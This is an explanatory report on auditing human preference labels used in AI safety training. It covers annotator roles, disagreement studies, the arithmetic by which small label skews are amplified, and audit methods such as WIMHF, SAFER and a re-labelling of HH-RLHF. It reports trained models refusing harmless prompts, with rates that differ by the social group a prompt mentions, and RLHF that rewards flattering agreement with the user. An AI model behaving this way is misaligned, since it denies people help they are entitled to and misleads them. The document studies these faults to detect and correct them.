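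In the role Coyne calls extension, annotators apply the developer's judgment to cases its staff have no time to decide. A label is correct if the developer would have given it, and the developer can overrule any annotator. OpenAI took this approach in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they generally turned away annotators who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. An outside auditor can check such labels against a published policy, but only the developer can settle what the policy means when it is unclear.

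In the evidence role, annotators tell the developer something it does not already know. If that is a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, the developer's opinion carries no special weight, and the right auditor is an independent expert such as a pharmacist. If it is what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive, an auditor can check it by asking a new sample of the community the same question. Coyne places Anthropic's early work in this role because in 2022 the company let its annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not screen them for agreement.

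In the authority role, annotators decide what the model should do because they represent the public, as a jury or a small legislature might. Coyne thinks no annotator has this authority alone. The group has to be a random or representative sample, and the developer must have agreed to accept its decisions. An auditor can check how the developer chose the group and whether the developer followed its decisions. But if the group decided that a chatbot should stay out of arguments about abortion, an auditor who disagrees has no authority to overrule it. Only another representative body could properly reconsider the question.

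These roles also call for different quality checks. Labelling firms often test annotators with gold questions, which are items with known answers mixed into the work. This makes sense when annotators are supposed to reproduce the developer's judgment. Measuring how often annotators agree makes sense for that role too, and for questions of fact. Coyne advises against both checks when annotators represent the public, because people with different views ought to give different labels. A firm that dismissed these annotators for failing the developer's gold questions would skew the labels toward the developer's opinions while believing it was removing errors.

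Developers often mix the roles without saying so. In its instructions for InstructGPT, OpenAI asked annotators to make sure that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whose idea of harmless they should use. Some annotators will guess at company policy and others will follow their own views, so the labels measure several things at once. An auditor cannot separate these things without knowing what each annotator was trying to do.

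In a worse version, which Coyne suggests calling "responsibility laundering", a developer can announce that its labels express the public's values while it still picks annotators who agree with it and overrules the rest. Responsibility for a harmful answer then seems to pass partly to the annotators, although the developer has kept nearly all the control. Coyne thinks the extension role has an advantage here because it leaves responsibility with the developer.

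Coyne's main recommendation is to collect separate labels for separate questions. Annotators would follow the developer on tone, experts would judge whether a dose is correct, community views would determine what is offensive, and a representative group would decide whether the model takes part in political controversies. For the painkiller question, a pharmacist would check the dose and someone else would check whether the policy allows the model to state it. This costs more, and Coyne concedes that someone still has to decide how much each label should count when they conflict. But it would make auditing much easier, because auditors could check each label against one standard instead of the several that usually lie behind a single preference between two whole responses.

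### When groups of people disagree about safety

Training can reduce annotators' mistakes, but studies of safety ratings suggest that no amount of training would remove all of their disagreement.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 chatbot conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke an unsafe reply. They dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 judgments of each conversation, whereas most labelling projects collect three to five.

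In-house safety experts had also labelled every conversation, and their label differed from the crowd's majority in 34 percent of cases. The experts judged the conversation unsafe and the crowd safe in 30 percent of all cases, while the reverse happened in only 4 percent. Whether an auditor would report that the crowd was systematically lax or that the experts were systematically strict depends on whose labels the auditor used as the standard. The experts write the rating guidelines, so their labels are probably closer to the developer's policy, but that makes them right only if the policy is the standard.

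In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 raters, spread evenly over 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, rate AI-generated images for harm. The differences between groups were modest. A woman's harm rating was higher than a man's with a probability of 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference, and a Black rater's was higher than a White rater's with a probability of 0.57. Overall agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, but the researchers had chosen the images because they had divided earlier raters.

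In the same study, raters judged both how harmful they found an image and how harmful others would find it. On the question about others, the two probabilities fell to 0.52 and 0.53, so the groups differed less when predicting other people's reactions than when reporting their own. A developer could therefore get somewhat different labels from the same annotators by changing a few words in the question, and neither set would contain more mistakes.

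Comparing how much a group's members agree with each other and with outsiders can distinguish a shared view from carelessness. Careless raters should agree with each other no more than with anyone else. Black raters from Generation Z agreed with each other almost 1.4 times as much as with other raters, which is hard to explain by inattention. But demographic groups don't always share a view. *GRASP* (2023), which applies the same measure to several datasets, found one in which raters aged 30 to 50 agreed with each other slightly less than with people of other ages.

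Differences between groups of raters can affect how a model trained on their ratings behaves. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected ratings of chatbot responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the responses 18 percent less toxic than women did. The researchers then trained models on one group's ratings at a time. Models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings did 5.0 points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'.

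So a labelling firm can shift a model's behaviour through whom it recruits, even if every annotator works carefully. The rule for combining ratings also affects behaviour. In the same experiments, training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than training on the majority vote. Majority voting discards the minority's judgment on every item, so if the same people are usually in the minority, their views largely disappear from the training set.

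Not every disagreement is legitimate. Some raters give the same item different labels at different times. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need better ways to separate sincere differences from rater error and badly designed tasks.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Developers usually hope that mistakes will average out over many labels. For one kind of mistake they are right. Let p be the share of annotators who really prefer an answer to a refusal, and let q be the chance that any label flips by accident, in either direction. The share of labels that favour the answer is then

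p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

If 70 percent prefer the answer and 10 percent of labels flip by accident, 66 percent of the labels will favour it (0.63 + 0.03). Accidental flips shrink the majority but can't reverse it unless more than half of all labels flip. With enough labels, the developer can measure the 66 percent very precisely and still train the model in the right direction.

Now suppose annotators who prefer the answer choose the refusal by mistake 10 percent of the time, perhaps because it is quicker to read, but nobody makes the opposite mistake. On a close question, where 52 percent prefer the answer, mistakes in both directions at that rate would leave 51.6 percent of labels choosing the answer. One-way mistakes leave 46.8 percent, so most labels now favour the refusal. Collecting a million more labels under the same conditions would not correct the result.

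Real labelling mistakes may not balance out evenly enough for averaging to remove them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for annotators who contradicted themselves. One annotator rated a chatbot's offer of help in reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rated the harm of a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100, and a reworded version at 0. Differences in values between groups cannot explain these swings, because each came from a single person.

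Such swings did not cancel in PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a labelling firm could not easily have screened these people out during recruitment.

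The consistent annotators were not necessarily right. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A firm that dropped its inconsistent annotators would also make its labels stricter overall, which might correct one skew or introduce another. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

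### How a three-point shift reaches the model

A small shift in the labels can cause a large shift in the model. In 2026, two researchers calculated how this can happen as part of a hypothesis about annotators under strain, but their calculation applies to a consistent shift from any cause.

If some condition, such as a misleading instruction, shifts annotators' preferences by d on a fraction f of the labels, the average over all labels shifts by f × d. Suppose annotators would otherwise split evenly between a refusal and an answer. If a fifth of the labels (f = 0.20) come from annotators who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the refusal (d = 0.15), the average shifts by 3 points, and annotators choose the refusal 53 percent of the time overall.

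The reward model turns these preferences into scores. It usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula in which the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If r is the refusal's score minus the answer's, then

P(refusal preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r))

where exp is the exponential function. Solving for r gives the natural logarithm of P / (1 − P). An even split means that r is 0, so neither response has an advantage. At 53 percent, r is ln(0.53 / 0.47), which is about 0.12. That is a small advantage, but a reward model that finds the same advantage on hundreds of similar questions will probably attach it to something they share, such as an apology followed by advice to see a doctor.

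Reinforcement learning then pushes the main model toward higher scores. To stop it from changing too much, the developer usually subtracts a penalty for departing from the model's starting behaviour. Call the strength of this penalty λ (lambda). In the ideal result of such training, the odds of one response against another change by this factor:

new odds = old odds × exp(r / λ)

If λ is 0.1, the factor is exp(0.12 / 0.1), or about 3.3. If refusing and answering are the only two responses, a model that was equally likely to give either now refuses about 77 percent of the time, a 27-point increase from a 3-point shift in the annotators' preference.

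The effect depends heavily on the penalty strength, λ. When λ is 1, the factor is only about 1.13, and the model refuses 53 percent of the time, which matches the labels. A weaker penalty exaggerates whatever is in the labels, including genuine preferences, so a small skew does little harm on clear questions. If 70 percent of annotators prefer the answer and a skew reduces that to 67 percent, a model that starts from even odds and trains with λ at 0.1 will still favour the answer by more than 1,000 to 1. Skew is most dangerous when people are nearly evenly divided, and in safety training this often happens on the borderline requests for which a developer most needs guidance.

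This result assumes that the reward model fits the labels perfectly and that the main model trains until it reaches the optimum. Neither holds in real training, so the formula should not be used to predict how often a particular chatbot will refuse. But it does explain why a developer should not dismiss a skew of only a few percentage points.

Testing the reward model on labels held back from training could easily miss the problem if the same annotators produced those labels, because the model then scores better for having learned their skew.

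Balancing the dataset doesn't always help either, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) found in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a mathematical analysis of flattery. They are concerned with annotators who, other things being equal, prefer a response that agrees with the user to one that is true. A dataset might contain 500 users who think a diet works and 500 who think it doesn't. If annotators reward agreement in both halves, an auditor who counted labels for and against the diet would find them balanced. The reward model could still learn to favour agreement with the user, because the labels favour it in both halves. To find the skew, the auditor would have to count how often the preferred response agreed with the user.

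### Why a thousand annotators may count as 48

Averaging is also less powerful than the number of annotators suggests. People at the same labelling firm often have the same guidelines, trainers and schedule, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Survey statisticians measure the effect of such similarity with the design effect, D:

D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of people in each group and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their judgments. A correlation of 0 means members of a group judge no more alike than annotators from different groups, and 1 means they all judge identically. Dividing the total number of annotators by D gives the equivalent number of independent annotators.

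Suppose 1,000 annotators, in five groups of 200, each provide one label, and the correlation within each group is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9, so the 1,000 annotators are equivalent to about 48 independent ones.

Correlation between annotators doesn't change the size of a skew, but it makes the skew much harder to detect. For a preference near 50 percent, the margin of error is about 3 points with 1,000 independent annotators and about 14 points with 48. An auditor who treated the 1,000 labels as independent would be far too confident in the result, whether she reported a skew or found none.

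Hiring more people at the same firms barely helps. If each of the five groups grew from 200 people to 2,000, the 10,000 annotators would be equivalent to about 50 independent ones, only two more than before. Spreading the original 1,000 over 50 groups of 20 would make them equivalent to about 345. A developer that wants more reliable labels should therefore consider adding vendors before adding annotators. However, adding vendors only reduces the effect of mistakes that differ between vendors. If the developer sends all 50 groups the same instruction to refuse when in doubt, all 50 will lean toward refusal, and the average will too.

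An AI judge is close to the extreme case, a correlation of 1, because it usually gives very similar verdicts on the same pair of responses however often the developer repeats the question. A thousand verdicts therefore provide little more information than one.

Nobody seems to have directly measured the correlation among annotators who compare responses for safety training. The value of 0.1 comes from the same 2026 paper as the three-point shift, where it is used as an illustration. Studies in other fields have found substantial correlations among people in the same group, particularly on attitudes and sensitive topics, so 0.1 is plausible, but the true value could be much lower or higher.

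### Could strain skew the labels?

The values of f and d in that paper are also illustrative. The paper suggests that skew could arise when annotators spend long periods reading about abuse, violence or suicide, which may change the responses they prefer. Under strain, they may favour a chatbot that sympathises immediately, validates whatever the user feels and is slow to suggest professional help. If many annotators work under similar conditions, their preferences could shift together, and averaging would not remove the shift.

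This could happen in two ways. Annotators might label disturbing text for a filter, as Sama's workers did, and carry the effects into a later job comparing chatbot responses. Or the comparisons themselves might be distressing if the prompts come from users in crisis.

The paper predicts that when a user hints at suicidal thoughts, an affected model will tend to offer support where another would decline with a stock phrase. Whether this skew is a fault depends again on the standard. The simplified OpenAI policy that Mu and colleagues describe calls for an empathetic reply that withholds methods, so a warm response might fit it well. A clinician might object if the model kept sympathising without ever mentioning where to get help.

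The paper proposes this effect as a hypothesis and does not show it in any deployed model. Its evidence that the work is stressful comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, with little on people who rank responses. A model may also seem warm because its developer wanted it to be, or because users see warmth that isn't there.

The hypothesis becomes less likely if annotators' preferences stay stable over time, after allowing for changes in the topics, the model and the instructions. A planned pilot study would compare three successive versions of an open model on 200 prompts, some from people in distress and some neutral. A positive result would show only that the measurements can detect differences in emotional style between the versions, not that strain caused those differences.

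The most direct test would be to follow individual annotators and check whether their preference for validating responses grows with the hours they spend on disturbing material. Outsiders cannot do this without the companies' records of who labelled what and when. Even the labels are hard to get. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, no open model had been released with fully open human preference data as of 2026.

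## Which audit methods can find skewed labels

Buyers of labels usually want evidence that several annotators, working separately, gave the same answers. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of AI systems working alongside human annotators, calls it a fundamental assumption of the field that labels are reliable when annotators agree on them. Low agreement is a useful warning. According to *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement, it can mean that the instructions are vague, the annotators need more training or the question is a matter of opinion. High agreement is weaker evidence, as a simple calculation shows.

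Suppose three annotators label questions about medicines that the developer wants the model to answer, and each wrongly prefers the refusal 90 percent of the time. Any two agree if both are wrong (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are right (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so they agree on 82 percent of the questions. The majority is right on 2.8 percent. These figures assume that the annotators make their mistakes independently. If they share a habit or a misleading instruction, they will agree even more often.

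A common refinement is to correct for chance, using a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each chose at random at their own usual rate. In the example p_e is also 0.82, so kappa is 0. Good labels can also produce a kappa of 0. If the questions were about making nerve agents and refusal was correct, annotators who refused 90 percent of the time would have the same agreement and kappa, but their majority would be right 97 percent of the time.

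Kappa can also be low when one answer is rare. In *BAIT* (2026), a study of how news articles trigger readers' cognitive biases, two annotators agreed in 45 of 50 articles on whether a "bandwagon effect" was present. Kappa was 0.23 because each annotator had marked the effect in only three or four articles.

A single score for the whole batch also hides the problem. Suppose those medicine questions make up a tenth of the batch, and the annotators are 95 percent accurate on the rest, half of which the model should refuse. Kappa for the batch would be 0.79. It would be 0.81 if the annotators were also 95 percent accurate on the medicine questions, and nobody would investigate a difference of 0.02.

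Comparing how often each annotator gives a particular label is more informative. In *BAIT*, one annotator marked "negativity bias" in 24 articles and the other in 11, which suggests that the first had a lower threshold rather than that either was careless. An auditor can make the same comparison for refusals if the labelling firm supplies an anonymous identifier for each annotator. This identifies annotators whose labels are more skewed than their colleagues', but it can't detect a skew that they all share.

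### Gold questions

Gold questions, the hidden test items described in the previous section, compare annotators with known answers instead of with each other.

*Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether AI judges prefer their own output, audited its annotators' ratings of chatbot responses. It removed annotators who repeatedly failed attention checks and had others redo their work. A separate team with more expertise then labelled 210 randomly chosen responses for comparison. The original annotators agreed with this team 91 percent of the time on average, and more than 84 percent of the time on every quality they rated.

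An average score on gold questions can hide a skew. If 21 of 210 gold questions were about medicines, an annotator who got 19 of those wrong and everything else right would still score 91 percent. The auditor therefore needs the results by subject and the direction of each mistake. Even then, only one or two of the 21 questions may be about the particular medicines that cause trouble.

Who writes the gold answers also matters. If the labelling firm writes them under its own rule to refuse when in doubt, the annotators who most favour refusal will score best. The developer should write the answers if its policy is the standard, and a pharmacist should write them if the question is whether a dose is safe. Whoever writes them will be tempted to choose clear cases, because annotators can dispute the answer to a borderline one. Gold questions are therefore probably weakest on borderline requests,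 where a small skew does the most damage.

### A second firm, or a second model

A developer can also send the same preference pairs to a second labelling firm and examine the disagreements. Suppose the firms disagree on 100 of 1,000 pairs. If neither firm leans more toward refusal, the first should prefer the refusal in about 50 of those. If it does so in 70, chance is a poor explanation, because it would produce a split that uneven less than once in 10,000 times.

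The comparison can show that the firms lean differently, but not which of them has departed from the policy. Someone still has to check the disagreements against the policy, though reading 100 pairs takes much less work than reading 1,000. A skew that both firms share will not appear among the disagreements, so the second firm should work from the developer's original policy and not from the first firm's guidelines, which may be the cause of the skew. There seems to be no published comparison of two labelling firms on the same safety pairs, so it is hard to say how often this method would reveal anything.

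Using several AI models as the second opinion is cheaper, but they tend to make the same mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked labels for online shopping with 21 judges, each a different combination of model and prompt. The correlation between their errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. By the design-effect calculation in the previous section, the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly reports that nine judges from seven model families were worth about two independent ones when assessing how pairs of sentences relate.

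In *SynthAVE*, a panel of judges did better than any single judge, although the labels were not safety labels. The results suggest that adding a model from another family helps more than adding another prompt for the same model. A developer whose labels came from one company's model should therefore check them with another company's model, but should not treat agreement between the two as proof that the labels are correct.

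### Re-labelling a sample from each topic

The most direct method is to have someone who did not produce the labels relabel a sample of the pairs. How the auditor draws the sample matters a great deal, because a random one can miss errors concentrated in a small topic. Suppose a batch of 10,000 pairs includes 100 about one group of medicines, and the annotators wrongly preferred the refusal in 80 of those. A random sample of 300 will contain about three of the 100, and the two or three mislabelled ones will look like ordinary slips.

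If the auditor instead sorts the batch into 20 topics and re-labels 30 pairs from each, she reads 600 pairs and should find about 24 mistakes among the 30 on these medicines. If she finds none in a topic, she can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 10 percent of its labels are wrong. Testing 20 topics at the 5 percent level will produce about one false alarm on average, so she should draw a fresh sample from any topic that looks skewed before she reports it.

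Sampling by topic can also reveal skews that cancel out across the whole batch. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that annotators under strain shift toward a type of response on some prompts and away from it on others. For example, they might lean toward answering questions about grief and toward refusing questions about drugs, while the batch as a whole looks balanced.

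The method can miss a skew that doesn't match the list of topics. If annotators refuse harmless questions that mention a particular religion, for example, those questions may be scattered across history, food and travel, with only a few in each sample. The auditor also needs the developer's policy or another reference standard to judge which labels are wrong. The people who re-label have leanings of their own, so a developer that wants to check its own policy staff should have other people do the re-labelling.

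### How many judgments are enough

The numbers above are small because the skew is large. A small one takes far more labels to detect. Suppose annotators should be evenly divided between a refusal and an answer, but a misleading instruction makes them choose the refusal 53 percent of the time. An auditor wants a test that raises a false alarm only 5 percent of the time and detects a shift of this size 80 percent of the time. The number of independent judgments she needs is

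n = [(1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.53 × 0.47)) / 0.03]² ≈ 2,200

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, and 0.03 is the size of the shift.

But annotators at the same firm don't judge independently. With the design effect of 20.9 from the earlier example, the auditor needs about 45,000 judgments. That figure assumes one judgment per person and groups of 200, so the auditor would need annotators from more than 200 groups, which is probably more than any developer uses.

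Enlarging the existing groups barely helps, as the previous section showed, and there is a limit to what it can achieve. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives how many judgments from a single group are worth n₀ independent ones when the correlation between them is ρ:

n = n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ)

With an illustrative correlation of 0.1 between judgments from the same group, 81 judgments provide as much information as nine independent ones. Collecting more judgments from that group can never provide as much information as ten independent ones.

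An auditor can avoid much of this difficulty by asking only how many labels in the developer's training batch are wrong, and in which direction. The developer mainly needs to know this, rather than what annotators in these conditions generally prefer, which the 45,000 judgments would show. A random sample of the batch can answer the narrower question whether or not the annotators influenced each other, because their shared mistakes are already in the batch.

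Suppose 6.5 percent of the labels wrongly favour refusal and 3.5 percent wrongly favour answering, again a net lean of three points. The auditor needs to find about 85 mistakes to distinguish this from an even split with the same test, so she has to re-label about 850 pairs. At two minutes each, that takes about 28 hours. This is practical for one batch but not for each of 20 topics, so an audit by topic will reliably find only large skews.

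### Comparing one batch with the next

Labels can also change during a project, for example when the firm hires a new team or adds a sentence to its guidelines. An auditor can look for this by plotting the share of refusals in each batch. With two batches of 1,000 independent labels, a difference of more than about 4.4 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. But a change in the prompts could also cause such a difference. To rule that out, the developer can put the same 100 pairs into every batch and compare only the labels on those pairs.

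*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) shows how much one annotator can change the labels. In the study's second round, three experienced annotators labelled items for the presence of stigma and agreed on 62 percent of them. In the third round, a new annotator replaced one of the three, and agreement fell to 39 percent. The new annotator found stigma in 66.7 percent of the items, while the other two found it in 30.0 and 24.7 percent. If each had labelled a separate batch of similar material, the new annotator's batch would have shown more than twice the rate of stigma of either of the others.

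The researchers noticed because all three labelled the same items. A firm that labels most pairs only once would need the repeated pairs to notice it. Comparing batches also can't find a skew that was present from the start. A change between batches is not always a fault, since the later batches may be the correct ones, but it gives the auditor a date to compare with the firm's record of new staff and new guidelines.

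### An audit of Anthropic's harmlessness data

Outsiders have been able to audit the Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF), a large set of safety preferences, because Anthropic published it. The dataset dates from 2022, and developers have used it to train more than 200 models. For the harmless part, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into a harmful response, then saw two responses and picked the one they considered more harmful.

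In *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues re-labelled about 4,200 responses, a random tenth of those that crowdworkers had chosen as the more harmless of two. They first read 400 conversations to develop categories. Only 11.8 percent of the responses were acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5 percent were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by producing a string of punctuation or saying it did not understand. The remaining 43.7 percent were harmful, and crowdworkers had chosen them because the alternative was worse.

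Most of these labels were correct, since a crowdworker who had to choose between two harmful responses was right to pick the milder one. She would probably pass a check using gold questions, and an auditor who asked only which response was better would probably approve her labels. Chehbouni and colleagues found the problem because they asked whether a developer would want a model to give the preferred response. An audit of preference pairs should include that question, since training reinforces the preferred response even if both were bad.

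They also trained three small, older models on the data to see what the models would learn from it. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-2 large from 2019, refused 0.1 percent of safe prompts in a standard test after training on the helpful part alone. After training on the full dataset, it refused 33.7 percent of safe prompts and 61.2 percent of unsafe ones.

Refusal rates for safe prompts varied with the group of people mentioned. GPT-2 large refused 92 percent of those with the term "African American" but 20 percent of those with "older". The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless part of the dataset, where crowdworkers were trying to provoke the model, while "old" and "young" appeared more often in the helpful part. The models seem to have learned to associate some groups with harm. When the researchers removed every prompt that contained any of 50 such terms, GPT-2 large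 refused 23.2 percent of safe prompts instead of 33.7, though one of the other two models barely changed. Because the problem came from which prompts the dataset contained, an auditor could have agreed with every label and still missed it.

For the audit, the researchers labelled each conversation themselves, and only once, so nobody knows how often another reader would have disagreed. They detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear in apologies for not understanding the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20 percent of GPT-2 large's outputs after training on the full dataset, so some of the measured refusals were probably apologies of that kind. Still, with a few people and some inexpensive training runs, the audit found two problems in a dataset that, by the researchers' count, over 1,000 papers had cited.

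### Finding out what the labels reward

Re-labelling by topic requires the auditor to guess where the skew might be. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method called WIMHF that searches for patterns without a list of topics. It has three steps:

1. A computer converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracts one response's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then describes each difference with 32 features, of which only about four apply to any one pair.
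2. A language model reads a few pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "refuses user's request". Another model checks the description on 300 other pairs.
3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, after allowing for the length of the two responses.

The researchers applied this to seven datasets. On LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, refusing a request reduced a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect they found there. They read the pairs in which this feature was strongest and found that one model had correctly declined a toxic request, and the user had voted for the one that complied. In HH-RLHF the preference was reversed, and complying with a violent or illegal request reduced the chance of winning by 14 points. A developer that mixed the two datasets would train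 its model on contradictory labels.

Movva and colleagues then swapped the preferred and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of the LMArena pairs where the feature was strongest, and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, was 46.2 percent, up from 8.9 percent with the original labels. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so training on the original labels had made the model prefer unsafe responses. The model's other scores did not fall measurably. This is the clearest evidence that correcting a small number of labels can repair a skew, though the corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. LMArena's users are members of the public who vote as they like, so the skew may be larger than a labelling firm's annotators would produce.

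The same method can reveal a problem before anyone pays for labels, because the first two steps use only the responses. If both responses to every question about medicines are refusals, no annotator's choice can teach the model to answer those questions. The developer can then generate more varied responses before labelling starts.

WIMHF finds broad patterns better than narrow ones. Its features captured about two thirds of what an ordinary reward model could learn from the same labels. It uses only 32 features for a whole dataset, so a skew that affects one question in 200 would probably not get its own feature. The method also does not show whether a preference is wrong. For example, HH-RLHF's annotators disliked responses that expressed uncertainty, and whether that is a fault depends on how often the model had good reason to be unsure.

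### A model of each annotator

Once an auditor has found a skew, she needs to know why the annotators chose those labels. Asking them is slow, and people often can't say accurately how they reached a decision. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) infer the reasons from the labels instead. An AI system marks which concepts appear in each conversation, such as a weapon or a follow-up question from the chatbot. For each annotator, the researchers then fit an annotator policy model, a few simple rules that predict when that person will call a response unsafe.

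The first test used AI annotators. One copy of GPT-4o was told to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted rules correctly showed which subject each copy ignored. For five ordinary AI annotators, the rules predicted between 71 and 83 percent of the labels, depending on the annotator, the dataset and the type of rule. The rules therefore mispredict a fair number of labels even for annotators that are probably more consistent than people.

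The researchers then fitted rules for each of the 123 human raters in DICES, the set of 350 chatbot conversations from the previous section, and compared them with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Three kinds of disagreement emerged, and each calls for a different remedy:

- Some raters had misunderstood the task. They marked a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the question was whether the chatbot's reply was safe. Better training should correct this.
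- Some had found a gap in the policy. They thought it unsafe for a chatbot to change the subject without objecting to a harmful remark, or to ask a friendly follow-up question about it. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them, so the developer needs to rewrite it.
- Some groups had different values. When a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, raters with a college education tended to call the reply unsafe, while those with less education called it safe. Someone has to decide whose view should count.

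Oesterling and colleagues admit that the last two are hard to separate, because clarifying a vague policy often means choosing between values. Their rules can also be hard to interpret. The rule that selected the conversation about tea refers to a chatbot "refusing to answer or comply", which seems a poor description of advice about a cough. An auditor should read the conversations a rule selects before acting on it.

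The method requires an identifier for every annotator and many labels from each. Each DICES rater labelled all 350 conversations, but an annotator who leaves after a few shifts might supply too few labels. The method also uses "safe" and "unsafe" labels, and its rules only cover reasons for calling something unsafe, so a developer would have to adapt it for preference pairs. If a firm already records which annotator gave each label, the method requires no extra time from annotators.

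### Removing suspect pairs automatically

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) look for bad labels by examining a reward model's internal activity. They trained a reward model on about 102,000 safety preference pairs, then used a sparse autoencoder to find the internal features that differed most between preferred and rejected responses. With GPT-4o's help, they selected 32 features related to safety. They scored each pair by how much safer the preferred response looked than the rejected one on those features, removed the lowest-scoring pairs and retrained the model.

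Removing 4 percent of the pairs improved safety scores slightly, from 92.3 to 94.2 for a small model and from 94.9 to 96.5 for a larger one. Removing 4 percent at random gave 93.0 and 94.3, so part of the smaller model's improvement may be noise. Removing 10 percent raised the scores less, to 93.4 and 95.8. Shi and colleagues suggest that heavier cleaning discards unusual borderline cases that the model needs.

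The method has a serious limitation for an auditor looking for needless refusals, because it learns what "safe" looks like from the same labels it is supposed to clean. If most of those labels wrongly prefer refusals to questions about medicines, the method may treat apologies and warnings as signs of safety and give the lowest scores to the few pairs that correctly prefer an answer. Automatically removing low-scoring pairs would then make the skew worse. The method seems better suited to finding labels that conflict with the rest of the dataset, and someone should read those pairs before deleting them.

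### Labels that record their reasons

With all these methods, auditors try to reconstruct a judgment after someone has made it. Lyu and Rahmani would instead record the steps in advance. In their method, a language model answers a fixed list of questions about each prompt and response. Eight fixed rules then turn the answers into one of five verdicts on each response, from "helpful compliance" down to "harmful compliance", and the response with the better verdict is labelled as preferred.

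An auditor can recompute every label from the stored answers without running the language model again. Lyu and Rahmani did this for all 465 pairs in their training set and got the same labels. They also used a program to prove that the rules never give contradictory verdicts. An auditor who disagrees with a label can find the answer or rule responsible.

But a reproducible label can still be wrong, because recomputing it repeats any mistake in the stored answers. Suppose the model files the question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix under chemistry, which the rules treat as a sensitive topic. If the model wrongly records that the user asked for a method, the rules will mark the refusal as preferred every time the label is recomputed. If it wrongly records that the user is studying chemistry, the rules will mark the answer as preferred, which is the label the developer wants,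 but for a false reason. If it gets everything right, no rule applies and the pair receives no label.

Ordinary AI judges have the same weakness. Lyu and Rahmani cite a 2026 study by Norman and colleagues in which the order of the responses strongly biased two judges. Both still gave almost identical verdicts when asked again, with a reliability above 0.95, so consistency doesn't rule out bias.

The stored answers therefore need their own check against human judgment. Lyu and Rahmani compared the model with six human raters on 200 prompts, and the model returned usable answers for 192. All eight failures were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm. The model refused or urged the user to seek help instead of filling in the form. That might be the right reply to a person in crisis, but it left more than a third of these prompts without answers. The model returned usable answers for all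 19 harmless prompts about self-harm.

A success rate of 96 percent hides this gap. A training set built this way could lose many of the examples that teach a model not to describe methods of suicide, and an auditor who read the remaining labels would find nothing wrong with them. To detect the loss, she would have to count the missing examples by topic. The sample is small, and none of the 356 prompts from which the researchers selected their training pairs failed in this way, so the problem may not arise in every dataset.

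Recording the steps may also improve the labels. Lyu and Rahmani trained a model on 443 pairs labelled this way, and it refused 40.5 percent of a set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, compared with 45.6 percent when the same labelling model acted as an ordinary judge. Refusals of toxic prompts did not differ detectably. The result is only suggestive, because the researchers designed this comparison after seeing their main results and their own system selected the pairs. They also did not test the question most important to an auditor, whether people find more errors with the records than without them.

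### What each method needs

Several of these methods need only the pairs and labels from the labelling firm, but deciding whether a pattern is a fault always requires a reference standard. In the table, "helps" means that an auditor can use the method without this access but will learn more with it, and "the developer's policy" means whichever reference standard applies. The last row is a form of behavioural testing in which the auditor trains a small model instead of asking for access to the developer's model.

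| Method | Pairs and labels | Annotator identities | Developer's policy | Trained model |
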